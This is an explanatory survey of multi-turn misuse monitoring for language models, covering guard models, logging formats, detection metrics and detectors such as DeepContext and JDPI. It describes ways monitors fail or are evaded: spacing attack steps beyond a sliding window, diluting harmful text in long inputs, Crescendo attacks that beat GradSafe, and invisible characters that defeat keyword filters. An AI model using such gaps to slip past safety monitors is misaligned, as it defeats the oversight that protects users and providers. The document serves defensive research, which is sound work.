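# Detecting malicious intent across sequences of prompts in the security monitoring of language models

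## What does it mean for malicious intent to be spread over several prompts?

Most people use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for harmless work, but some want help with fraud, computer intrusion or weapons. The companies that run the models watch for such cases with monitors, which are systems outside the model that read its traffic and can flag or block it. Early monitors mostly judged one message at a time. This works when a user states a harmful aim outright, but much less well when the user spreads it over several messages that each look like an ordinary question.

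In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) define a harmful aim h as spread over a series of requests q₁ to qₖ if all the requests together can accomplish h but no single one can. In the test set they use, k ranges from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. Under this definition, the harm comes from the combination, so even a perfect inspection of each request may find nothing. The definition depends only on what the requests can achieve together, so someone with no harmful aim could also send a series that meets it.

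### How a chat model receives a conversation

A chat model by itself has no memory between requests, so the application usually sends the whole conversation each time, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes for Claude. The conversation is a list of messages, each with a text and a role ("user" for the person, "assistant" for the model). The model generates the next assistant message from this list. When the person replies, the application adds the reply and sends the longer list.

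Providers now also offer to store the history themselves. OpenAI can keep a conversation under a lasting identifier, and Anthropic has a trial feature in which later requests carry only the new messages. The model still processes the earlier turns, and OpenAI still bills them as input. Whether the client or the provider stores the history, the provider has the earlier messages whenever the model answers, so checking only one message at a time is a design choice.

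A turn is one user prompt together with the model's response to it, and a session is one continuous conversation whose turns share a history. Usage varies. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) counts every message from either side as a turn, which doubles the number of turns in the same conversation.

### What a guard model does

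A guard model is a classifier trained to label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Earlier tools were built to moderate online posts. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explains that those tools suited chatbots poorly because none separated the risk in a user's request from the risk in a model's answer, and each enforced one fixed policy.

Meta's Llama Guard is itself a small language model. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required answer format. The first word of the output is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability the model assigns to that word serves as a score. If the word is "unsafe", the next line lists the violated categories.

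Later guard models modify this scheme. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", for material whose harmfulness depends on context. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that traditional classifiers are not given the policy they enforce and have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a written policy as input each time they are used, and they can classify a single message or a full chat.

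A guard model that receives a whole conversation does not necessarily judge it as a whole. To build Llama Guard's training data, Inan and colleagues took only the first human prompt from each conversation in an existing collection. Qwen3Guard receives the dialogue with an instruction to judge ["ONLY THE LAST USER's query"]. Earlier turns may help such a model interpret the latest one, but neither Llama Guard's training data nor Qwen3Guard's instruction directs the model to assess whether the turns are harmful in combination. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one dataset of harmful dialogues made of harmless-looking turns, Llama Guard missed 99.8%, even with the history in its input.

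### An example: five questions about a login system

Consider an invented session. A user tells a chat model which company's login system they are interested in and asks five questions, on these subjects:

1. how single sign-on, one login for many programs, works
2. when the system locks an account after failed attempts
3. how the help desk resets a forgotten password
4. which accounts are usually exempt from the second login step
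5. what the login records contain and how long companies keep them

Any of these prompts could come from a training manual. Together they cover how people get in, what stops them, where the exceptions are and what traces they leave. A new administrator preparing a security review needs that overview, and an intruder would want it too.

A guard model that reads the messages one by one passes all five, and it is right to pass each one. A monitor that reads the whole session still has no information about who is typing. If the administrator and the intruder wrote the same words and got the same answers, a monitor that works only from the text would have to give both transcripts the same score. Shen and colleagues start from the same difficulty, that one sequence of harmless-looking turns may come from an attacker or from an ordinary user. Real transcripts are rarely identical, because people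 differ in wording, in order and in what they follow up, and a monitor has to rely on such differences to tell attackers from ordinary users.

### Content, capability and purpose

The phrase "detecting malicious intent" covers three tasks that need different evidence.

A monitor may look for harmful content, which is text that is harmful because of what it says, regardless of who asked for it. Threats and working malware are examples. Guard models mainly look for this kind of content.

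A monitor may look for harmful capability, meaning what the answers enable. Shen and colleagues define this as a function of the dialogue so far, including the response the model is about to give. The function equals 1 if the information would be enough for a capable person to achieve a given harmful aim, and 0 otherwise. Somebody has to specify the aim, but nobody has to infer what the user is thinking. For the login session and the aim "break into this company", the value may stay at 0 to the end if the model answers in general terms.

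A monitor may instead look for malicious purpose, meaning what the user intends to do with the answers. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that nobody can reliably deduce a user's true intent from the request alone. They gave three leading models two requests for identical actions that opened with different reasons. All three models refused one request and carried out the other. Their decisions evidently depended on the stated purpose, and any user can claim a legitimate one.

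Linder and colleagues conclude that a refusal policy should rest on the technical substance of a request: how much of an attack the response would carry out, how bad that attack would be, how much expertise it takes, how much the response helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. An administrator and an intruder who ask the same question are therefore treated the same, which is consistent but doesn't help tell them apart. The scheme also scores each prompt in isolation, which Linder and colleagues list as a limitation because many small contributions can add up to a large one.

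In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, two researchers at Cisco, Berlin and Swanda (2026), make a related proposal that keeps intent but labels it separately. They give each whole conversation two labels, "intent" for an attempt to cause or obtain harm and "content" for harmful material that appears in it. If only intent is positive, someone tried and the model refused. Content alone can be positive when a user asks for a summary of a forum thread that turns out to be abusive. If both are negative, the conversation is clean, and if both are positive and the system itself produced the material, a safeguard has failed.

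"Intent" here is narrower than purpose, because it covers only attempts that a reader can recognise in the text. The login session would probably get two negative labels, whoever typed it. Readers disagree even about visible attempts. Berlin and Swanda had three people label 392 conversations for non-violent crime, using the same detailed written definition. They disagreed on intent in 30.1% of cases, while three language models given the same definition disagreed in 8.4%. The models evidently applied the definition more uniformly, but that is not evidence about what the users had in mind.

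The same confusion appears in test data. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* warns that a positive label means a malicious attempt by the user in some datasets and a harmful answer from the model in others. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a detector for multi-turn conversations, uses both meanings. Its label records a jailbreak (a response that the model's safeguards should have prevented) when the monitor sees responses, and malicious intent in the query when it sees only prompts. The intent label comes from a language model that plays the attacker with an assigned objective and marks its own prompts as benign or malicious. A good score on such data does not carry over directly to real users, because the experimenters assigned the attacker's purpose, whereas a provider does not know a real user's purpose.

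### How much a monitor reads

Observation scope is the amount a monitor reads before it judges, which can be one turn, one session, or several sessions or accounts together. In the login example, a monitor with a scope of one turn gets a single question and its answer, and a monitor with a scope of one session gets all five questions and answers. A monitor with the widest scope could also find that questions about the same company had come from the same account a week earlier, or that the five questions had each come from a different account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions monitoring at this widest scope for behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate.

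For some years, monitors have been taking in more of the conversation. The moderation tools that preceded Llama Guard scored pieces of text, and the first guard models separated prompts from responses without assessing the conversation as a whole. Anthropic's earlier classifiers checked the model's outputs in isolation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with classifiers that evaluate each response in its full conversational context, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. For picture stories whose hateful meaning emerges only over several images, *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) recommends that providers keep the user's inputs in order and evaluate their accumulated meaning before generating the next image. Shen and colleagues trained a monitor that reads the whole dialogue together with the response that has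 not yet been delivered.

### Measuring detection

Studies repeatedly use four measures to test whether a wider scope helps. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are malicious.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious sessions that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are malicious, here 16 of 65, or about 0.25. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which here is about 0.38.

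If the same monitor instead checks 500 malicious and 500 harmless sessions, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it flags 400 of the malicious sessions and 25 of the harmless ones. Precision rises to 0.94 and F1 to 0.86, although the monitor has not changed. Because misuse is rare in real traffic but common in test sets, Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10% instead of F1. Even that limit is generous, since in the table above it would allow 98 false alarms for at most 20 true ones.

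F1 can also fail to show that a monitor is close to useless. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) compares two ways of reading 2,400 conversations, roughly half of them malicious. In one configuration, scoring each turn separately and flagging the conversation if any turn looked malicious gave an F1 of 0.625 and a false-positive rate of 0.86. Scoring the conversation as one text gave an F1 of 0.636 and a false-positive rate of 0.59. On an evenly split set, a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667. The detector had no training on multi-turn conversations and cut long ones off at 512 tokens (word fragments), so the comparison is weak evidence about whether monitors should score single turns or whole conversations.

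Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on records of AI agents, language models that act through software tools, with harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests. A monitor that read only the agent's current message and rated the action in it had a recall of 0.784. A monitor that rated the same actions using the full history had a recall of 0.943 at the same limit on false positives. A third, which read the full history and judged the intent of the tasks together, had a recall of 0.956. Most of the gain therefore came with the history, and little came from judging the tasks' combined intent instead of rating individual actions.

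One language model wrote all the agents' messages in that test and simulated all the tools, so the figures may not hold for real traffic. A monitor confined to single messages can reach the recall of 0.784 only if most of the harmful records contain at least one step that looks suspicious by itself. An agent has to act, and its actions can reveal its aim. The login session consists only of questions and answers and contains no such step.

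## How are prompts, responses and the links between them recorded?

To assess the five login questions as a sequence, a monitor must receive them together, in order and with their answers. During the conversation, it can take them from the latest request, which usually contains the history. After the conversation ends, the monitor relies on the log, as does any investigator checking what an account did last week.

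### The fields of a logged exchange

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide one exchange into eight stages, from the user's prompt through document retrieval and tool use to the final response, and set out what an application should log along the way. A plain chat passes through only some of these stages. A useful log of such a chat has eight fields.

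| Field | Content | Use to a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker role | user, assistant or tool | separates what the user asked for from what the model supplied |
| Text | the message itself | main evidence for content and capability |
| Time | when the message arrived | order and pace of the questions |
| Conversation identifier | a code that all turns of one session share | groups turns into sessions |
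| Account | the login or access key behind the request | groups sessions |
| Tool calls | actions the model requested, with inputs and results | shows actions as well as words |
| System prompt | the developer's standing instructions to the model | shows what the application is for |
| Detector verdict | a guard model's label or score | shows what an earlier check concluded |

The log should store the raw text of each prompt. Attackers can put invisible characters between the letters of a word, so that a person still reads "steal" but a keyword filter doesn't detect it. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the raw input with a normalised version, because a large difference suggests hidden characters. If the log keeps only the normalised version, that evidence is lost.

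The role field can be wrong, because a client that resends the history with each request can insert assistant messages that the model never wrote. The provider knows that its model generated the latest response, but it has to check earlier ones against its own log.

### OpenTelemetry: the messages

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the data that software emits about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for one call to a model. The span can hold the input messages in the order the model received them, the output messages, the system instructions and a conversation identifier. Each message has a role and one or more parts, such as text or a tool call. A tool call and its result share an identifier, so a reader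 can match them.

Earlier versions produced a separate event for every message. According to the database company Greptime (2026), the project dropped that design because long conversations produced many small events that were hard to query and correlate. The current design repeats a lot of text instead. If the client resends the whole history with each call, the nth call has 2n − 1 input messages and one output message. Over n turns, the log stores n² + n messages, although the conversation has only 2n. The log therefore stores 30 messages for the ten-message login session and 2,550 for a 50-turn session of 100 messages. However, the last span alone is enough to reconstruct the conversation.

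By default, the spans don't contain the text of instructions, inputs or outputs. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing this text unless the developer opts in, because it is sensitive and often large. Developers who opt in can put the text on the spans, or store it elsewhere under separate access controls and record only a reference to it. OpenTelemetry recommends the second option where volume or privacy is a concern.

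The conversation identifier may be missing from a record. Logging software should fill it in when it is readily available, for instance when the provider keeps the history. An application that manages its own history may add one but does not have to. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal for the website software Drupal, describes what happens without a shared identifier. Drupal's components marked related calls with their own prefixes, and every dashboard or debugger had to parse the prefixes to regroup the calls. One new prefix was released before any existing tool could read it.

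OpenTelemetry's attribute list, *Gen AI*, also has no attribute for the user's account, so an application must supply that from elsewhere. Its closest match for a detector verdict is a set of evaluation attributes with a score, a label and an explanation. The label is necessary because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" under one evaluator and "not relevant" under another. These attributes suit quality checks better than security alerts, and others have started to define more suitable ones. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*, part of the company's own OpenTelemetry package, requires a risk category and a severity and leaves the risk score optional. In May 2026, the GitHub user eeee2345 (2026) proposed five attributes for threat detections, none of which is a confidence score: rule, rule set, severity, action and a correlation identifier.

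The generative AI conventions may still change. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026) reports that the repository had no official release by 21 August and marked the conventions as in development.

### The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework: the finding

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) provides a common format for the alerts that security teams collect from many products. Version 1.8.0, which AWS dates to 16 March 2026, added fields for AI systems. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a machine-readable copy of development version 1.9.0, shows what those fields contain.

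The main addition is the "message context", which has fields for the AI's role in the exchange, a conversation identifier, the client application, the service that handled the request, and the number of tokens in the prompt and the response. It has no field for the text of either, as lmodel's full list of its properties shows. An investigator could learn that someone sent a 40-token prompt and received 600 tokens in reply, but not that the prompt was about accounts exempt from the second login step. A vendor can put the text in a general-purpose field, but another vendor's software would not be set up to look for it there.

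OCSF does have a standard form for a detector's conclusion, the "detection finding", with a place for confidence. Query's *Detection Finding*, a vendor's version of the schema, explains that the confidence level refers to the accuracy of the rule behind the finding. A low level means that the rule is broad and may catch harmless activity. The separate numerical score is whatever the source product reported, so a score of 70 can mean different things in different products. Some findings have no number, such as a sample from the data company Tenzir about a suspicious script download, which gives its confidence only as "High".

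In lmodel's rendering, the AI fields attach to three kinds of activity record (calls to an interface, operations on a data store, and processes) but not to findings. To trace an alert back to a conversation, a team therefore needs an identifier that appears in both the finding and the activity record.

### STIX 2.1: the relationship

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for exchanging intelligence about attackers, their tools and their campaigns. Members of OASIS, the standards body responsible for STIX, approved version 2.1 on 10 June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). The latest revision is the set of draft corrections in *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (OASIS, 2025).

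STIX usually records a relationship between two things as a separate object. MITRE's *Relationship Schema* lists some of this object's fields, including an identifier, the times it was created and last changed, and a reference to its creator. Other fields point to the two related objects and give the type of relationship, such as "uses" or "targets". An optional confidence value from 0 to 100 records how sure the creator is that the information is correct. Two analysts can therefore publish different relationships between the same two objects, each with its own confidence value.

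STIX has objects for user accounts, files, malware and threat actors, but none for a prompt, a response or a conversation. Organisations can define their own object types, but other organisations' software may not be able to process them.

None of the three standards defines an object for a prompt. OpenTelemetry comes closest with its user message, but the messages in its examples have no identifiers, so a link to one has to refer to a span and a position in a list. OpenTelemetry has removed its older `gen_ai.prompt` attribute, and the newer `gen_ai.prompt.name` holds the name of a reusable prompt, such as "analyze-code", rather than what a user typed.

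### Observed and inferred links

A link is a recorded relation between two items. Some links are observed, because the system that logged the items also produced the relation. For example, the provider's software sends a prompt to the model and receives the response, so it can record which prompt the response answers. Links showing that two items came from the same account, or that one followed the other in a conversation, are also observed. Salesforce, a business software company, stores such links as references between records. In its *AI Agent Interaction Message DMO*, each message can point to its parent message, session, conversation and user.

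Other links are inferred. For example, an analyst may judge that one prompt continues the aim of another, but this is an interpretation of the two texts, and another reader or model may reject it. It is easy to mistake an inferred link for an observed one. An analyst can observe that the same account sent both prompts but can only infer that the same person did, because people share accounts and one person can have several.

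Only inferred links need a confidence score. An observed link can also be wrong, through a software fault or a forged history, but the remedy is to correct the record. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a note on the design of STIX 2, makes the same distinction. It explains that the producer of a threat indicator "is not up for debate", so STIX stores the producer as a reference inside the indicator. A confidence value for that reference would make no sense. STIX uses relationship objects for relations that people can dispute.

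### The login session as records and links

Suppose the login session left the following records. All identifiers, times and scores are invented.

| Prompt | Time | Subject | Response | Guard verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 09:02 | how single sign-on works | R1 | safe |
| P2 | 09:05 | when the system locks an account | R2 | safe |
| P3 | 09:11 | how the help desk resets a password | R3 | safe |
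| P4 | 09:14 | which accounts skip the second login step | R4 | safe |
| P5 | 09:20 | what login records contain and how long companies keep them | R5 | safe |

All ten messages belong to conversation C-204. The same account had another conversation, C-188, about the same company a week earlier. The log contains no system prompt. A monitor might record these links, among others:

| From | Link | To | Kind | Confidence |
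|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | answers | P4 | observed | – |
| P5 | follows in the same conversation | P4 | observed | – |
| C-204 | comes from the same account as | C-188 | observed | – |
| P4 | continues the aim of | P3 | inferred | 0.85 |
| P5 | continues the aim of | P4 | inferred | 0.60 |
| C-204 | continues the aim of | C-188 | inferred | 0.40 |

P3 and P4 both concern ways to bypass the ordinary login, so they likely serve a common aim. P5 fits that aim less closely, since people also ask about login records because of data protection law.

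OpenTelemetry's conventions can express the observed links inside a conversation, but they define no field for recording that one prompt continues the aim of another. An OCSF finding could report the whole session, with one confidence score for everything in it. In STIX, each inferred link could be a relationship with its own confidence, but someone would first have to define an object for the prompts. To record everything in the two tables, a team has to combine the formats or add its own fields.

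### Confidence in a link and confidence about the user

The scores in the second table measure confidence in the links between prompts, not whether the user is malicious. A careful administrator working through a security review asks closely connected questions, so the links between them should get high scores. Links may deserve very low scores when a malicious user jumps between topics.

The law of total probability shows how the two kinds of confidence are related. Let L be the claim that P5 continues the aim of P4, and M the claim that the user is malicious. Then

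P(M) = P(M | L) · P(L) + P(M | not L) · P(not L).

Suppose, again using invented figures, that 2% of users who ask such connected questions are malicious, compared with 0.5% of users whose questions are unconnected. With a link confidence of 0.60, the probability of malice is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.005 × 0.40 = 0.014, or 1.4%. Even if the monitor became certain of the link, the probability would rise only to 2%, the share of malicious users among everyone who asks connected questions. The calculation treats 0.60 as a probability, which is justified only if the monitor's scores are calibrated.

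Uncertainty also accumulates along a chain. If a monitor's conclusion depends on four inferred links, each with a 0.9 probability of being right, and their errors are independent, the probability that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In practice the errors are probably not independent, since one misreading of the user's aim can affect every link, so the true probability may be far from 0.66.

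There is a similar gap in AWS's 0–100 confidence scale for security findings. In an example from its documentation, a finding of data theft based only on a statistical deviation in network traffic gets low confidence because nobody has verified the theft, however clear the deviation is. With prompts, several people can at least read P4 and P5 and say whether they seem to belong to one task, which is easier than judging the user's purpose.

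### What the log loses

Truncation removes text to save space. OpenTelemetry lets logging software shorten individual messages. If it keeps only the first 200 characters of each, most of the login questions survive intact but most of the answers are cut short, so a monitor can no longer judge what the answers would enable. If a system instead drops the oldest messages, a long conversation loses its opening, which in the login session contains the company's name. A record should at least show that something is missing. OCSF has an object for strings that a security product may have truncated, but many logs have no such marker. For example, one older logging mode in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a library of safety checks for chat models, silently skips any message whose role it does not recognise.

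Redaction removes names and other personal details to protect users. Replacing every company name with the same placeholder would hide that C-188 and C-204 concern the same company, which is much of the reason for linking them. A consistent code for each company would preserve the link without revealing the name. Some systems go further and record whether a check passed or failed, but not the text it checked. A guardrail library from Mend does this by default because many logging systems are not safe for personal data. A reviewer then cannot judge whether the result was right or run a better detector on the same text.

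Without the system prompt, a log may not show the setting in which the user's prompts were sent. The five login questions would be routine in a training assistant for a company's own IT staff but odd in a recipe application. OpenTelemetry stores system instructions separately from the chat history and records each only if the developer opts in, so a log can easily have one without the other. Even a complete log does not establish the real setting, because a user with direct access to a model can write the system prompt and may describe a setting that does not exist.

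Short retention limits how far back a monitor can look. If a provider deletes conversations after 14 days and a user asks one of the five questions every ten days, the log never holds more than two of them at once. A monitor could keep a score or a summary after the text is deleted, but it would have to select what to keep from the first question before the other four arrived. Longer retention avoids that problem, but it means storing the private conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong.

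## How do trained detectors carry the history of a conversation?

The simplest way for a monitor to use the earlier turns of a conversation is to give the whole conversation to one classifier, which returns a single score. Many guard models already accept whole conversations, so a monitor for the login session would only have to send the ten messages as one text. Researchers have looked for alternatives because this method gets slow as conversations grow and, more seriously, because classifiers tend to overlook harmful material in long texts.

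### Pasting the conversation into one classifier

Most text classifiers are now transformers, neural networks that break a text into tokens and compare every token with every other. A text of N tokens therefore takes about N² comparisons in each layer of the network. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* gives the example of 24 messages with 256 tokens each, a total of 6,144 tokens, which takes about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Reading the messages separately would take only about 1.6 million (24 × 256²), but the classifier could then not compare words in different messages.

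Faster hardware shortens the time needed to process a long input, but detectors can still miss harmful text in it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful texts in neutral Wikipedia passages and tested 15 configurations of guard models. On average, the models flagged 73% of the harmful texts when the whole input was 256 words long, 61% at 1,024 words and 23% at 32,768 words. The size of the drop varied widely between models. WildGuard fell from 86% to almost zero, while gpt-oss-safeguard fell only from 84% to 69%.

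Chen and colleagues also filled the input with copies of the harmful text to test whether length itself caused the loss. Recall dropped by 18 points between the shortest and the longest inputs, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless. Most of the loss therefore came from harmless text diluting the harmful passage. A transformer combines information from different tokens using attention weights that add up to 1, so more filler leaves less weight for the harmful passage. In the six models Chen and colleagues examined, the passage's share of attention at the point of decision fell by a factor of three to five.

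One of their remedies is to split the input into chunks and check each one, so that any harmful text makes up a larger share of the chunk containing it. This works if the input contains a harmful passage. The login session doesn't, so a classifier that checked two questions at a time would again be judging harmless-looking fragments.

Another remedy is a sliding window, which covers only the latest turns. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave four language models either the whole conversation or the last five turns. Three of the models had a higher F1 with five turns, and the fourth scored the same with either input. However, an attacker can get around a window by spacing the steps of an attack further apart than the window's length.

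Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, varied how much of a conversation the detector scored at once. They used GradSafe, which calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make it begin its answer with "Sure". Harmful prompts call for similar changes, so GradSafe scores a prompt by how closely its changes match that shared pattern. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, where 0.5 is chance. With 537 human-written attacks and 2,000 real conversations, AUC was 0.81 when they scored each prompt alone and kept the highest score, 0.76 for groups of three prompts and 0.74 for all prompts at once. With a different underlying model, Qwen2.5, scoring the whole history worked best, but its AUC was only 0.59.

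GradSafe did best on the human-written attacks when it scored each prompt separately, probably because many of these attacks contain at least one prompt that looks suspicious by itself, and adding harmless prompts dilutes that prompt's effect on the score. Sheta and colleagues also tested 149 successful attacks of a type called Crescendo, in which an automated attacker starts with innocuous questions and gets the model to supply the harmful content. AUC was 0.50 for single prompts. For groups of three it was 0.31, which means an attack usually scored lower than an ordinary conversation. GradSafe failed on these attacks because its pattern comes from single harmful prompts, and the attacks contain nothing like them.

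### DeepContext: a running state

DeepContext, a detector from the company Highflame, learns from whole conversations. It keeps a running state, a list of 2,048 numbers that it updates after every turn.

An encoder first turns the user's latest prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a text, so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. Albrethsen and colleagues trained the encoder to give more weight to words that matter for safety policies. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, then combines the new embedding eₜ with the old state hₜ₋₁:

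zₜ = σ(W₁eₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

rₜ = σ(W₂eₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

cₜ = tanh(W₃eₜ + U₃(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b₃)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ cₜ

Training sets the values of W, U and b. σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list rₜ controls how much of the old state goes into cₜ, the candidate for the new state. The list zₜ controls how far each entry moves from its old value towards the candidate, from 0 (keep the old value) to 1 (replace it with the candidate).

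Because the state has a fixed size, the hundredth turn takes no more computation than the second, but information from earlier turns fades. If an entry of zₜ stays at 0.2, each turn keeps 80% of the old value, and after ten turns only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original contribution is left. In the login session, the network has to set how much of the first question to keep before it receives the question about exempt accounts. The numbers in the state also have no labels, so an analyst cannot tell from them which earlier turn raised the score.

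The state could obscure a blatantly harmful request made in a single turn, so the final classifier calculates the probability of harm from both the state and the embedding of the latest prompt.

Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext and nine other detectors on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations.

| Detector | F1 | Recall | Precision | Time per turn (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
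| DeepContext | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 19 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 125 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 317 |
| DeBERTa prompt-injection detector | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 4 |
| Google Model Armor | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 81 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 64 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 43 |
| AWS Prompt Attack Guardrails | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 235 |
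| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 77 |

DeepContext's recall and precision imply about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the harmless conversations. It flagged attacks after 4.2 turns on average. It took 19 milliseconds on both a large and a small graphics processor, and 474 milliseconds without one. The times for the cloud services and GPT-5 nano include network delay. The paper also reports a second time for Granite Guardian, 1,430 milliseconds, so the speed comparison is less reliable than DeepContext's own result.

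Albrethsen and colleagues attribute DeepContext's lead to its running state. Their test does not isolate the state's effect, because the detectors also differ in their encoders and training data. DeepContext was trained on 437,058 conversations, including some from three of the collections used in the test, although not the same conversations. It also led on a benchmark of single prompts, where there is no history to carry, with an F1 of 0.98 against 0.88 for the runner-up. At least part of its advantage therefore probably comes from the encoder and its training. Running the same encoder without the recurrent network on the same conversations would show how much the state adds.

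### The hierarchical detector: attention across messages

The hierarchical detector, from the security company Zscaler, keeps the messages separate instead of combining them into one state. It reads up to 256 tokens of each of the latest 24 messages from the user and the model, but leaves out the model's final response.

An encoder processes each message separately, producing one embedding for the message and one for each token. A small transformer then compares the message embeddings, which are labeled by position and speaker. It can also use the token embeddings from any message to detect a revealing phrase whose details were lost in the message embedding. The transformer outputs one embedding for the whole conversation, which a classifier uses to calculate the probability of a jailbreak.

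Leaving out some learned transformations, the comparison produces a weighted sum of the message embeddings s₁ to sₙ:

a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

The weights are positive and add up to 1. A plain average would make each weight 1/n, so in the login session the question about exempt accounts would count for a tenth, the same as the explanation of single sign-on. Attention calculates the weights from the messages, so the question about exempt accounts can count for more because a question about help desk resets came before it.

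On 14,038 test conversations, the detector had an F1 of 0.9394, a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. The best competitor was Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's flagship Opus model, with a recall of 78.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The paper reports an F1 of 0.8691 for Opus 4.7, which is 0.07 below the detector's. However, the same table lists a precision of 90.6% for Opus 4.7. If that and the recall are right, its F1 is 0.84 and the gap is 0.10.

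The developers also removed parts of the detector to measure what each contributes.

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| No token lookup | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| No comparison between messages | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Plain average of the messages | 75.6% | 4.6% |

All four versions use the same type of encoder and the same test set, so their results are better evidence for the design than DeepContext's comparison with other products. Comparing the messages accounts for most of the gain in recall, and looking up tokens mainly prevents false alarms.

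The table also helps explain the lead over Claude. The plain average has an F1 of 0.83, about the same as the recalculated figure for Opus 4.7. Training on 98,626 conversations of similar kinds thus brought even a crude way of combining messages close to the performance of a much larger general model. All four versions receive the same history, so the table compares ways of combining messages but doesn't show how well a detector would do with only the latest message.

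### JDPI: distances to known examples

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested the same detector with and without conversation history. Their method, JDPI, compares a text with typical harmful and harmless examples.

They first adjust an encoder using pairs of labelled texts, so that two harmful texts get similar embeddings and a harmful and a harmless text get dissimilar ones. They then sort the embeddings of each class into groups and take the centre of each group as a prototype. For a new text, JDPI measures the distance d₁ to the nearest harmful prototype and the distance d₂ to the nearest harmless one. The score is

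p = 1 / (1 + exp((d₁ − d₂)/T)),

where T controls how sharply the score reacts to the difference. With d₁ = 0.2, d₂ = 0.6 and T = 0.5, the score is about 0.69. JDPI flags the text if the score reaches a threshold, which was 0.60 in the version with the best result.

The version of JDPI with history joins all the user's prompts so far and embeds them again at every turn, because JDPI has no memory of its own. For the login session, it would score P1, then P1 and P2 together, and so on up to all five. The version without history scores each prompt alone.

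Both versions follow an "any-turn" rule, which flags a conversation if the detector flags the input at any turn. The rule makes sense for blocking, since a monitor acts on the first alarm, but it also means that a false alarm at any turn flags a harmless conversation. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of inputs and the errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmless ten-turn conversations. Under this rule, an ordinary classifier built on the same embeddings flagged every conversation in the test, including the harmless ones.

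The test had 896 conversations.

| JDPI input | Accuracy | Missed attacks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 77.23% | 6.34% | 51.22% |
| All prompts so far | 89.29% | 4.23% | 21.95% |

Including the conversation history reduced false alarms from 168 to 72 and missed attacks from 36 to 24, but the exact figures depend on the stage of training. Before the last phase of training, JDPI flagged everything, with or without the history. Over the five rounds of the last phase, its accuracy with history ranged from 83.5% to 89.3%, and in each round it was about nine points or more above its accuracy with the current prompt alone.

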